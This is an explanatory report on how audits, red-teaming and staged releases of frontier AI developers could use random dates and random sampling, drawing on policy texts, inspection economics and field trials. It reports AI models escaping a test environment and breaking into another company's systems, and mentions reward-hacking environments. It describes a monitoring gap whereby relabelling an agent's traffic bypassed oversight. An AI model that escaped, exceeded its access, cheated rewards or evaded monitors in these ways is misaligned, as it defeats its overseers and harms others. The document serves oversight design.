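# Randomised audits, red-teaming and staged releases for AI developers

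## What can be left to chance, and how AI developers are checked now

An audit of an AI developer is an independent check of its systems, records and practices against a stated claim or rule. The choice of date affects what the auditor finds. A company might claim, for example, that its software monitors everything its internal AI agents do (agents are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code). If an auditor tells the company in March that the audit will begin in June, the company has three months to prepare. Engineers can switch on monitoring for projects they had exempted, somebody can tidy the incident log, and managers can rehearse likely questions with their staff. The auditor will then correctly find that the company is well monitored in June, but the same may not have been true in March.

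Suppose instead that the letter gives notice of an audit some time in the next twelve months, without a date. The company can still prepare, but the only reliable way is to keep the monitoring on all year. Whenever the auditor arrives, they will see something close to an ordinary day.

The difference between announced and surprise audits is easy to overstate. Some of the repairs the company rushes to make for June will last, which is a fair argument for announcing audits. There are also things no company can change in three months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, points out that surprise may add little when what is being assessed is hard to manipulate in advance. For example, a company can tidy a log in an afternoon, but usually needs longer to change habits that a model picked up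 over months of training.

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses. A red team might try to persuade a model to help with a weapon, or to get an agent past the monitors undetected. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available to successive groups of users and decides before each new group whether to continue the release, pause it or withdraw the model. An unannounced audit is one that the developer knows may happen within some period, without knowing the date.

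Audits, red-teaming and staged releases involve choosing a day, the logs to read, the safeguards to attack or the users who get access first. A person usually makes the choice, and often that person works for the developer. The choice can be made at random instead.

### Three jobs for a random draw

In the example of the two letters, the purpose of chance is surprise. An auditor could also surprise a company by picking a day and keeping it secret, but people who pick days have habits. They avoid August, or they come back soon after a bad report, and a company that keeps records of past visits can learn the pattern. A random draw has no pattern to learn. According to Charnock and colleagues, unannounced inspection is standard practice in international nuclear safeguards, in food and drug manufacturing and in British food hygiene enforcement. Even with random dates, a promise of exactly one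 audit a year makes part of the schedule predictable. If the audit happens in the second month, the company knows that there won't be another in the remaining ten.

Fair sampling is a different matter, and it comes up because an auditor cannot read everything. The agents of a large developer can produce more logs than any team could get through, so the auditor reads some of them and reasons about the rest. If the company chose the logs, that reasoning has no footing. If a draw chose them, the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the share of logs that show a failure and *n* the number that the auditor draws. When *n* is small next to the whole pile, the chance of finding at least one failure is

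1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With failures in 2% of the logs and a draw of 100, that comes to about 87%. A hundred logs that the company picked support no such figure, however honest the company is. (The sum assumes that the auditor recognises a failure on seeing one, which is a large assumption when the logs record an AI agent's work.)

Random sampling can also limit how much secret material developers have to share. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could test a random sample of a developer's reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward, to see whether a model can get rewarded for cheating. Developers guard these environments closely, but sharing them would do harm mainly if they were shared in bulk. A small random sample therefore does the developer relatively little harm, and the auditor can still use it to learn about the whole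 set.

Medical trials assign patients at random so that the groups can be compared fairly, and a staged release can do the same with users. Suppose a developer gives a new model to a tenth of its users first. If that tenth consists of customers who asked for early access, and they set off more misuse warnings than everybody else, nobody can tell whether the model or the customers are responsible. Choosing the tenth at random avoids this problem because, apart from the model, the two groups then differ only by chance, and statistics can estimate how large such chance differences are likely to be. Experimenters call the users who wait a holdout group.

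There are too few AI developers for a good comparison of surprise and scheduled audits. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. If a regulator randomly chose three of them for surprise audits and gave the other three a date, there would be only 20 ways to split the group. Even if surprise made no difference, all three surprised companies would behave better than all three of the others once in 20 tries. A popular model has millions of users, so there are enough of them to compare, but better evidence on how surprise affects firms has to come from industries with hundreds or thousands of sites to inspect.

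An audit can have one of these features without the others. For example, an auditor might arrive unannounced but read only the files the company hands over, without sampling any records. Another might schedule the visit in advance and choose log entries at random on arrival. That sample would be fair, but it would cover only what the company had left in the logs by then.

Randomisation serves different purposes in different practical steps. Choosing between kinds of schedule, setting how often audits happen, and drawing the dates and keeping them secret all depend on surprise. An unannounced red-team exercise does too, but once the team is inside, it needs a fair sample of logs or safeguards to test. Estimating how common violations are from audit results depends above all on a fair sample. Randomising the order of a staged release allows comparison, as do field trials of inspections, in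 which researchers randomly choose which firms get a surprise visit to test the effect of surprise. Comparing whole policies draws on estimates from all of this work.

### The checks in force in December 2026

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that developers who let outsiders see non-public information usually did so under bespoke contracts, and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. The companies' own safety policies left them the same latitude. In several policies quoted by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI undertakes to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate". Since January, governments have extracted promises, one US state has passed an audit law, and evaluators have started working in the offices of two developers.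 The question for each of these checks is who picks the date, and whether any part of it is unannounced or chosen by lot.

The White House accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is the broadest of them in the United States. Its four points cover internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the model does what its makers intend), real authority for the staff who run those controls, independent evaluation, and review by a board committee. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the administration had announced no means of enforcing it.

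The September text had no deadlines. Those came out of a meeting on 3 December between the administration's AI task force and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December 2026 each company is to announce a plan for technical controls, and to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

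All of these dates are public, and the one that concerns auditors is a deadline for hiring them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and agree with its auditor to start in the summer. The company and the firm it pays therefore decide when the audit takes place, and the commitments do not provide for surprise visits or random selection.

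Illinois has gone further, at least in law. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally Senate Bill 315) is the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations must "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the Act's main section, which requires them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Neither the company nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Within 30 days of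 receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit duty has not yet begun. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first crosses the threshold if that is later. The developer will hire the auditor, and the Act requires an audit every year but does not set the day or let a state official set it. The audit clause does not provide for unannounced visits or random selection of material. Other dates in the Act are flexible too. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

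The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This is narrower than an audit in the Illinois sense, because the evaluators test a model and need not look at how the company runs itself. The developer is responsible for bringing them in and, in practice, also controls the timing, because outside evaluators of frontier models have mostly worked through an external interface in the period before release, and the developer sets the release date. The provision contains nothing about unannounced or randomly selected evaluations.

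### Evaluators inside the building

The newest check is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period with access similar to an employee's. After short pilots earlier in 2026, Anthropic began giving this access in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture among the company's evaluators. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

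Anthropic has a right to redact, and has used it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on that material. This is a decent safeguard against a misleading report, but the public still sees only the evidence that the developer left in, and random selection at an earlier stage would not change that.

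Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised evaluators "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the internal risk teams. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous access to scheduled visits. An evaluator with such access could in principle open a log at any time without booking a visit, which is probably the closest any frontier developer now comes to facing a surprise inspection. But the evaluator chooses what to open and when, rather than leaving this to chance. Staff also know that the evaluators are there, and Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see.

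OpenAI instead arranges outside assessments by agreement. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time for it to fix problems before anyone publishes them. In November it reached agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, has sections on scoping, the secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

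Two of the four have said how long their stay is. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, under "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site assessing only the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. In both cases the company and the assessor agreed on the period and the subject beforehand, as in the June audit, though the visits are longer and the access is much better.

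Critics have focused mostly on access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and thinks the pilots may well satisfy the White House accord, but argues that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) take a similar view. The fixed dates matter too, because if everyone knows when a six-week assessment will take place, even an assessor with complete access learns mainly about those six weeks.

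The accord, the Illinois Act, the EU provision and the embedded agreements show no visible use of chance, either through unannounced audits or through random selection of what the auditor will examine.

### Assurance levels, and the room that exists for chance

Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

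The scale also bears on who chooses the dates and samples for an audit. An auditor who lets the company choose the week and the logs is taking two more things on trust, and it is hard to see how that auditor could rule out deception. Yet Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep assessments, reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring, none of which has a random element.

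Existing rules would need little change to allow a randomly timed audit. Illinois requires a developer to retain an auditor each year. The developer could sign the contract in January and leave the starting date to a draw, and the auditor's right to all reasonably necessary materials seems broad enough to allow random selection of logs. The obstacles are practical. The Act lets developers insist on security measures such as on-premise review and limits on note-taking, so the vetting and equipment would have to be ready before anyone knew the date. Charnock and colleagues count those arrangements among the main difficulties of an unannounced visit, and they expect developers to be less willing to accept such visits voluntarily. The auditor contracts due by 31 December are an early chance to find out whether developers would agree, since a clause about dates is easier to put into a new contract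 than an existing one.

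## Choosing between scheduled, triggered, unannounced and continuous audits

Charnock and colleagues compare four ways to schedule audits. Ad hoc assessments happen when a developer and an evaluator agree to one. Periodic assessments come at fixed intervals, event-based assessments follow an agreed trigger such as a serious incident, and unannounced spot checks fall on random dates. Charnock and colleagues would prefer to have evaluators inside the company all the time, and treat the four as stopgaps until that is possible.

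### Four ways to pick a date, and the case for never leaving

Ad hoc audits are the easiest to arrange because neither side commits to repeating them. On METR's first such visit to Anthropic, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents, and the two sides made only tentative plans for a follow-up. The visit uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses, so ad hoc audits can be useful. But a developer that chooses when to invite auditors may invite them when it expects good results, so a run of clean ad hoc audits is weak evidence.

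Periodic audits, such as one every three months, let the auditor reuse the access arrangements, check that the developer has fixed the problems found last quarter, and compare one report with the next. But the developer has time to prepare for each audit, and the riskiest change of the year may come a week after the auditor has left.

Event-based audits deal with that last problem. The trigger could be a jump in a model's capabilities, new tools or permissions for internal agents, a change to the monitoring, or an incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and the research group Redwood Research then investigated on site for six days instead of the planned two. But most triggers are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on the developer to report them promptly. Some triggers,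 like the Hugging Face break-in, also occur only after harm has been done.

An unannounced audit can show how a company operates on an ordinary day, and can also test whether the findings of a planned review still hold a few weeks later. Charnock and colleagues say that, besides requiring advance vetting, such an audit might force a developer to pause or modify a large training run. That seems a better reason to limit what auditors may interrupt than to give developers notice, since auditors can read logs and check agents' permissions while a training run continues.

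One argument for continuous access is that even a thorough review is soon out of date, because AI companies keep putting new models into internal use, giving agents new tools and altering the monitoring. Evaluators who stay can examine changes as they happen, learn the company's systems once instead of every quarter, and follow a repair until it works. Other American industries already have continuous oversight. Slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present, every nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and the main national bank regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

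Permanent evaluators are expensive, and after years of sharing an office with company staff they may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues from outside the company should periodically review the findings. Where continuous access is not yet feasible, they recommend periodic reviews of flexible length, with follow-up after events. They list spot checks as an option but do not include them in this fallback.

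Listing advantages and drawbacks does not settle how much weight each deserves. Economists have studied the narrower question of how to schedule a limited number of inspections to get the most out of them. Their answers depend on a few assumptions, some of which fit AI developers much better than others.

### Does the auditor want information or effort?

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) is the most useful starting point. It models a firm whose quality is either high or low. From time to time the quality is reset, and the new quality is more likely to be high if the firm has been working harder. Customers cannot see quality, so the firm's earnings depend on its reputation. A regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the current quality to everybody. The regulator announces its inspection rule at the start and keeps to it, which economists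 call commitment.

If the firm would work hard anyway and the regulator inspects only to learn about quality, the best schedule is a fixed one. Just after a visit, the regulator knows the quality, so going back the next day would waste money. As time passes, the quality is more likely to have changed, until another visit is worth its cost. That happens at a predictable time after the last visit, so a random visit would usually come too early, when there is little to learn, or too late.

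Now suppose that the regulator has no use for the information and only wants the firm to keep working. Effort today pays off for the firm only if quality is still high when the next inspector arrives. Let *r* be the interest rate at which the firm discounts the future, *λ* the rate at which quality is reset, *k* the cost of effort and *T* the time until the next inspection. The firm keeps working only if, at every moment,

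E[e^(−(*r*+*λ*)*T*)] ≥ *q*, where *q* = *k*(*r*+*λ*)/*λ*.

The left side is the weight the firm currently gives to the next inspection, where E is the average over the possible dates. The weight is close to 1 when the inspection is imminent and close to 0 when it is far off.

With fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to slack on the day after an inspection. The regulator has to make the gap short enough to motivate the firm even then, so the longest gap that works is ln(1/*q*)/(*r*+*λ*). As the next date approaches, the firm has more reason to work than it needs, so some of the regulator's spending on inspections is wasted. A constant hazard avoids this waste because an inspection is equally likely in every period, however recent the last one was. The firm's motivation is therefore the same every day, and the regulator can set it at exactly *q* by inspecting at a rate of (*r*+*λ*)*q*/(1−*q*).

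Inspecting at random can greatly reduce the number of inspections needed. If the interest rate is 10%, quality resets once a year on average, and effort costs a fifth of what a perfect reputation earns, then *q* is 0.22. A regulator with fixed dates has to inspect about every 1.4 years, while one that inspects at random with a constant hazard can get the same effort by inspecting every 3.2 years on average.

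Most regulators want both information and effort from firms. The best policy for them begins with what Varas and colleagues call a holiday, a fixed period after each inspection with no further inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects with some probability. If it doesn't inspect then, the chance of an inspection at any moment stays constant until the next one. A regulator of many firms could keep one list of recently inspected firms, which it leaves alone, and another of all the rest, from which it picks at random regardless of how long each firm has been waiting.

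Varas and colleagues also find that fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, because the regulator then inspects so often for information that the firm is already motivated to keep quality up. Random dates work better when inspections are expensive or effort is expensive for the firm. They also work better when quality changes very quickly and inspections are cheap enough to be correspondingly frequent, because a firm can then improve quality just before a scheduled visit.

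AI developers are a mixed case by these tests. Safety work is expensive because it uses staff and computing power that the company could spend on its next model. Inspections are expensive because evaluators are scarce, and a company can switch monitoring on or off within a day. These conditions favour surprise audits, with a short inspection holiday or none. But outsiders still know little about how developers run their internal systems, so a first thorough audit would provide valuable information. It would make sense to schedule that audit, give it plenty of time, and begin random visits afterwards.

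The firm in this model fears for its reputation and pays no fines. Varas and colleagues expect that moderate fines would shift the best policy towards reviews on fixed dates, because firms would need less extra motivation. For now, the reputational version is closer to the American situation, where the White House accord has no announced means of enforcement. Reputational pressure works only if audit results become public and somebody acts on them. If customers keep buying from a developer that has failed an audit, the company has little to fear from audits, whenever they happen.

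### An auditor that might not turn up

A constant hazard of a surprise audit is difficult for the auditor to maintain, because it must keep paying for visits that it expects to find nothing, and nobody can tell if it skips one. After a year without a surprise audit, the developer does not know whether it was lucky or the auditor has stopped doing them.

In *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) study this problem for a company that reports on itself. The company always knows whether it is complying, but breaches sometimes happen despite its best efforts. The regulator can inspect and impose fines up to a limit, but cannot bind itself to a rule. Achim and Knoepfle look for the cheapest arrangement in which the company always does its best and reports honestly.

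The answer is to inspect the company at equal intervals, and charge it nothing, as long as it reports that it complies. When it admits a breach, it pays a lump sum and then a running fine until it has fixed the breach, and inspections stop in the meantime. The lump sum grows as the next inspection approaches, so the company cannot gain by keeping quiet in the hope that the problem will go away. If an inspector finds that the company falsely reported compliance, it pays the maximum penalty.

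Predictable dates work here because the company notices at once if the regulator misses an audit. It then concludes that oversight has lapsed and stops trying. The regulator knows this, so it turns up. Random dates weaken this pressure. The regulator would follow a random schedule only if it were equally content with every date on it. But then it could always audit on the earliest date at the same expected cost, so the randomness saves nothing.

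Predictable inspections are best here because the regulator cannot commit to a policy in advance, not because of self-reporting. When Achim and Knoepfle let the regulator commit, random inspections at a constant rate become strictly cheaper, even with self-reports still in place. Honest reports strengthen the case for random inspections, since they supply the information that was the main reason for fixed reviews in the model of Varas and colleagues. The cost difference also grows with the speed at which compliance can change. If it can change very quickly, the cost of scheduled inspections rises without limit, while the cost of random inspections falls.

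An audit firm that an AI developer hires and pays is poorly placed to commit to unannounced audits, because each visit costs the firm money and annoys its client. Achim and Knoepfle describe an arrangement in German banking supervision that avoids this problem. The European Central Bank or the German supervisor, BaFin, schedules the audits, and the Bundesbank carries them out, so the body that decides on an audit does not bear its cost. An AI developer's contract could similarly let a third party pick the date at random and require the auditor to go.

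They also suggest inspecting a fixed share of a large group and publishing the results, so everyone can see that inspections are continuing. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the twelve months to April 2021. Six AI companies are too few for this, but a single company has many systems and millions of logs. An auditor could promise to examine, say, 5% of a company's systems every month and publish the count.

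The assumption that a company knows whether it is complying fits AI developers worst. During its stay at Anthropic, METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing one setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Even an honest company cannot report such a gap before somebody finds it. Unannounced audits are useful against shortcuts that a company knows it is taking, but surprise would not have helped here, because a company cannot hide what it does not know about. Finding such gaps takes skilled people, good access and time, which are all easier to arrange for a scheduled or continuous assessment.

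Self-reports also need to be checked by inspections. Achim and Knoepfle give the example of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had come to trust manufacturers to certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work.

### Preventing breakdowns and producing breakthroughs

The best choice also depends on the purpose of the company's effort. Achim and Knoepfle mention related work on inspectors who can commit to an inspection policy, in which random inspections are best when the company has to avoid a breakdown and predictable ones when it has to achieve a breakthrough. The difference comes from how a company that neglects its duties weighs a punishment that may not come for some time.

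Imagine that the inspector closes down any project where it finds neglect, and that neglect always leaves evidence. Take work that prevents accidents, such as guarding a nuclear plant. If the company neglects it, there is a 50% chance each year of an accident that ends the project. The inspector can come after exactly two years, or toss a coin between one year and three. The average date is the same. But an inspection can punish the company only if the project is still running. After two years the chance of that is 25%. With the coin toss it is the average of 50% and 12.5%, which is about 31%. The random date therefore frightens a negligent company more, for the same number of visits. (The sum ignores interest.)

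The chance of surviving until the inspection is a convex curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so spreading the dates raises the average chance. But with the coin toss, a company that isn't inspected after one year knows it won't be inspected for another two. The inspector needs to spread the dates without ever revealing that no inspection is coming soon, and a constant hazard rate does that.

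A fixed date is cheaper, however, for inspecting a start-up that is funded until it makes a discovery. An honest company has a 50% chance each year of making the discovery and completing the project, while one that diverts the money never finishes. The investor pays for an inspection only if the project is still running by then. With an honest company, the chance of having to pay is 25% for a fixed date after two years and 31% for the coin toss. A dishonest company will still be there whichever method sets the date, and the inspector will catch it. Fixed and random dates do equally well if effort makes no difference to how long the project lasts and evidence of neglect never disappears.

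A safety auditor at an AI developer would mostly check work that prevents breakdowns, such as monitoring, security and testing before release, which favours random audit dates. The developer is also racing for breakthroughs, but while diverting money delays the start-up's discovery, skimping on safety may bring the developer's next model sooner by freeing people and computing power. If an audit can do little once the model is out, neglect shortens the time in which the audit matters, just as an accident would, and this strengthens the case for random dates. Fixed milestones would suit a different kind of promise, such as developing a better test for deception by a certain date.

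Two other assumptions fit frontier AI developers badly. First, no auditor can close one down over a failed audit. Realistic punishments are bad publicity, a delayed release or a lost contract. The weaker the punishment, the more often the auditor has to come, and if it is too weak, no frequency is enough. Second, accidents don't usually end the project. OpenAI carried on after its models broke into Hugging Face. A company that expects to survive its accidents also expects to be there when the auditor arrives, so random dates lose most of the advantage they have in the nuclear example.

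In both examples, the inspector could find old neglect no matter how late the visit, but evidence at AI developers does disappear, which is the better argument for unannounced audits there. If a company can tidy up just before a visit and leave no trace, auditing on random dates is the remedy.

The choice of schedule therefore depends partly on record-keeping. If staff cannot alter or delete the logs, an auditor who arrives on an announced date in June can still read what the agents did in March and see which projects had monitoring turned off. Such logs partly replace unannounced audits and may well cost less. They do not reveal conduct that is never logged, such as managers telling engineers to dismiss alerts without investigating them.

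### Going where the data points

Triggered audits send auditors where something looks wrong, and targeted audits send them to developers that seem risky. This can work very well. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) describes how New York City looked for homes that landlords had illegally divided into smaller units, a serious fire hazard. When inspectors followed up the complaints they thought most urgent, they found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of cases. This rose to over 70% after the city's analysts combined data from several departments to predict which buildings were worst.

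Che and colleagues show how the same approach can fail. In their model, the risk at a site switches unseen between high and low, and the inspector learns about it only by inspecting. An inspector who visits only when the current data makes a visit worth its cost does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data.

Each clean visit lowers the inspector's estimate of a site's risk, until a visit is only just worth its cost. The inspector then visits less often. Fewer visits provide less evidence of safety, while the real risk may be rising again, so the estimate never falls any further. Data could save money by identifying sites that are safe enough to leave alone, but this inspector never collects enough evidence to identify one. A better inspector keeps making some visits that cost more than their immediate benefit, because they provide information about the site's risk.

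The result can change if whistleblowers or victims come forward often enough, because the inspector then hears about sites that nobody is visiting and following the data becomes worthwhile. New York received such reports as complaints.

Most of the triggers that Charnock and colleagues list would reach an auditor through the developer. A regulator that waited for them would be much like the inspector who follows the data, except that the inspected company would also supply the data. Che and colleagues also find that an inspector's wish to learn deters violations only while the inspector knows something that potential violators do not, and an AI developer usually knows more about itself than its auditor does. Their model assumes a large number of people who each occasionally get a chance to break the rules, so the exact result need not hold for six big companies that plan ahead. But the blind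 spot does not depend on the number of potential violators. Triggered audits need to be combined with a minimum number of random audits, carried out even when all the news is good, and a way for employees to reach the auditor directly.

### If the evaluators never leave

One argument for continuous access is that it makes surprise audits unnecessary, because evaluators who are present every day have no audit date to keep secret and leave developers no gap in which to relax. This argument has some theoretical support. Once evaluators have their laptops and permissions, each extra check costs little, and in the model of Varas and colleagues, low inspection costs favour a regular routine.

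Evaluators can be present all the time and still not examine everything. At OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigation involved so much material that METR and Redwood Research had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Suppose a team can examine six of a developer's 120 systems each week, leaving 95% unexamined. If the team works through a list that the staff know, whoever runs the hundredth system knows it won't be examined for the first sixteen weeks. If the team instead draws six systems at random every Monday, each system has a 5% chance of being examined that week, even if it was examined the week before. This is again a constant hazard, applied to systems instead of companies. Random selection also keeps evaluators from choosing systems out of habit or sparing a team they have come to like.

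Nuclear regulation shows that inspectors can have permanent access to a site and still inspect it unannounced. The *Inspections* rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations gives resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees. It also requires the operator to ensure that its staff do not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally announces visits by inspection teams, which need help from the plant, but not the daily work of resident inspectors. Resident inspectors also inspect at night and at weekends, and the NRC sets no fixed hours for these inspections.

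The rest of the programme combines the other schedules. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) sets baseline inspections for every plant at intervals from three months to four years, with a minimum number of items to examine each time. Plants whose performance declines get additional inspections, and plants where something has gone wrong can get them too. Inspectors choose the items mainly by their importance for risk, drawing partly on the operator's own risk analysis, so the operator can guess which equipment they are likely to examine. That is sensible for equipment such as pumps, which cannot prepare for an inspection. An AI developer's embedded evaluators would do better to choose some systems by risk and the others at random.

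A frontier developer will usually meet several of the conditions in the table at once, so its schedule should be a mixture.

| Condition | Schedule that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and evaluator are trying out a new kind of audit | Ad hoc | Easy to arrange, though clean results prove little |
| The auditor mainly needs to learn how things work, or to find flaws the company does not know about | Scheduled, with plenty of time | The company cannot hide what it does not know |
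| The company could knowingly cut corners and tidy up before a visit | Unannounced, with a constant hazard | No day is safe for cutting corners |
| The auditor needs both information and steady effort | A short holiday after each audit, then a constant hazard | An immediate second visit teaches little, and later visits should stay unpredictable |
| Staff cannot alter the records of past conduct | Scheduled is often enough | The auditor can read about the months before the visit |
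| Nobody can tell whether the auditor is skipping random visits | A public timetable, until a third party draws the dates | Everyone notices a missed appointment |
| The company has promised a research result | Fixed milestones | A company that stalls will still be there on the date |
| A serious incident or a major change has occurred | Triggered, in addition to a minimum of random audits | Triggers alone leave quiet places unexamined |
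| Evaluators have permanent access but cannot examine everything | Continuous, with some systems and hours drawn by lot | Staff cannot predict where the evaluators will look next |

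## What field trials show about surprise inspections

The case for random inspection dates has so far rested mostly on economic models, which assume that companies calculate the odds of a visit more carefully than most real ones do. Researchers have also tested surprise inspections on fish sellers and hospitals, and have studied how cities and bus passengers behave when they can tell they are being checked. None of these studies involved AI developers.

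There is good evidence on whether inspections improve behaviour, but much less on whether surprise adds anything. Researchers can answer the first question by comparing places that had an inspection with places that didn't. To answer the second, they need to inspect every place in the comparison but make the inspection predictable for only some of them.

### Inspections with no announced group

Some of the best evidence that inspections work comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly picked firms in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson matched 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. They reported that the inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury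 costs.

The Californian inspectors came without warning, so it is tempting to count this as a success for surprise. But no workplace in the study received a letter with a date on it. Perhaps the inspectors pointed out dangerous machines and the firms repaired them, which would have happened after a scheduled visit too. The random draw made the comparison fair and cannot show what the lack of warning contributed. (Whether the agency should have gone to the riskiest workplaces instead is a separate matter.)

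In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery for audits of how they had spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared towns that had already been audited with towns that hadn't. They estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%, mainly because politicians came to fear legal consequences. Every town faced the same lottery, and none had a fixed date to prepare for. The auditors also examined money that the town had already spent, so a mayor might still hide some records after the draw but could not change how past contracts had been awarded.

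So random audits can change behaviour, at least where somebody acts on the findings. If scheduled audits work equally well, the Brazilian and Californian results are just as good an argument for them.

### Hidden fish in Chile

The most informative test of surprise itself took place in Chilean street markets. Chile bans the fishing and sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduce, but hake is a staple for people on low and middle incomes, and many stallholders used to sell it anyway. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe an experiment they ran with the national fisheries agency during the September 2015 ban.

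Chilean stallholders travel between markets in groups, setting up in one on Wednesdays and Sundays, for example, and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of the 106 groups in the five central regions outside Santiago to receive inspections. Inspectors confiscated any hake they found and fined the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings.

Two further random draws set the schedule for each of the 83 groups. Some groups got visits on the same days and at the same time every week, while the researchers picked new days each week for others. Separately, some groups were due one visit a week and others two. The inspectors followed their instructions without knowing they were part of a study.

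The researchers measured success with mystery shoppers rather than the inspectors' own records, because sellers hide their fish from inspectors. They trained 29 shoppers, mostly women in their forties, who looked like typical customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and tried to buy hake, asking for it even when none was on display.

| Schedule | Groups of sellers | Change in the share of stalls selling hake | 95% margin of error | Cost per fish saved |
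|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 39 | −6 points | ±16 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable | 44 | −19 points | ±18 | $4.51 |
| Once a week | 49 | −16 points | ±18 | $4.13 |
| Twice a week | 34 | −7 points | ±19 | $17.79 |

The changes are relative to the markets with no planned inspections, where sales also fell during the month. Each group of sellers appears twice in the table, once for predictability and once for frequency.

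Unpredictable visits cut illegal sales about three times as much as predictable ones, whose effect could have been zero. The margins of error are wide and overlap, but both estimates include uncertainty about the same 23 groups without planned inspections. Comparing the two schedules directly removes much of that uncertainty. If the schedule made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The estimate for unpredictable visits stayed between 16 and 20 points when the researchers allowed for stalls that had closed and for sellers who had heard about inspections elsewhere.

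Surprise inspections cost the agency about 10% more because inspectors had to be available on more days, but they still cost much less per fish saved.

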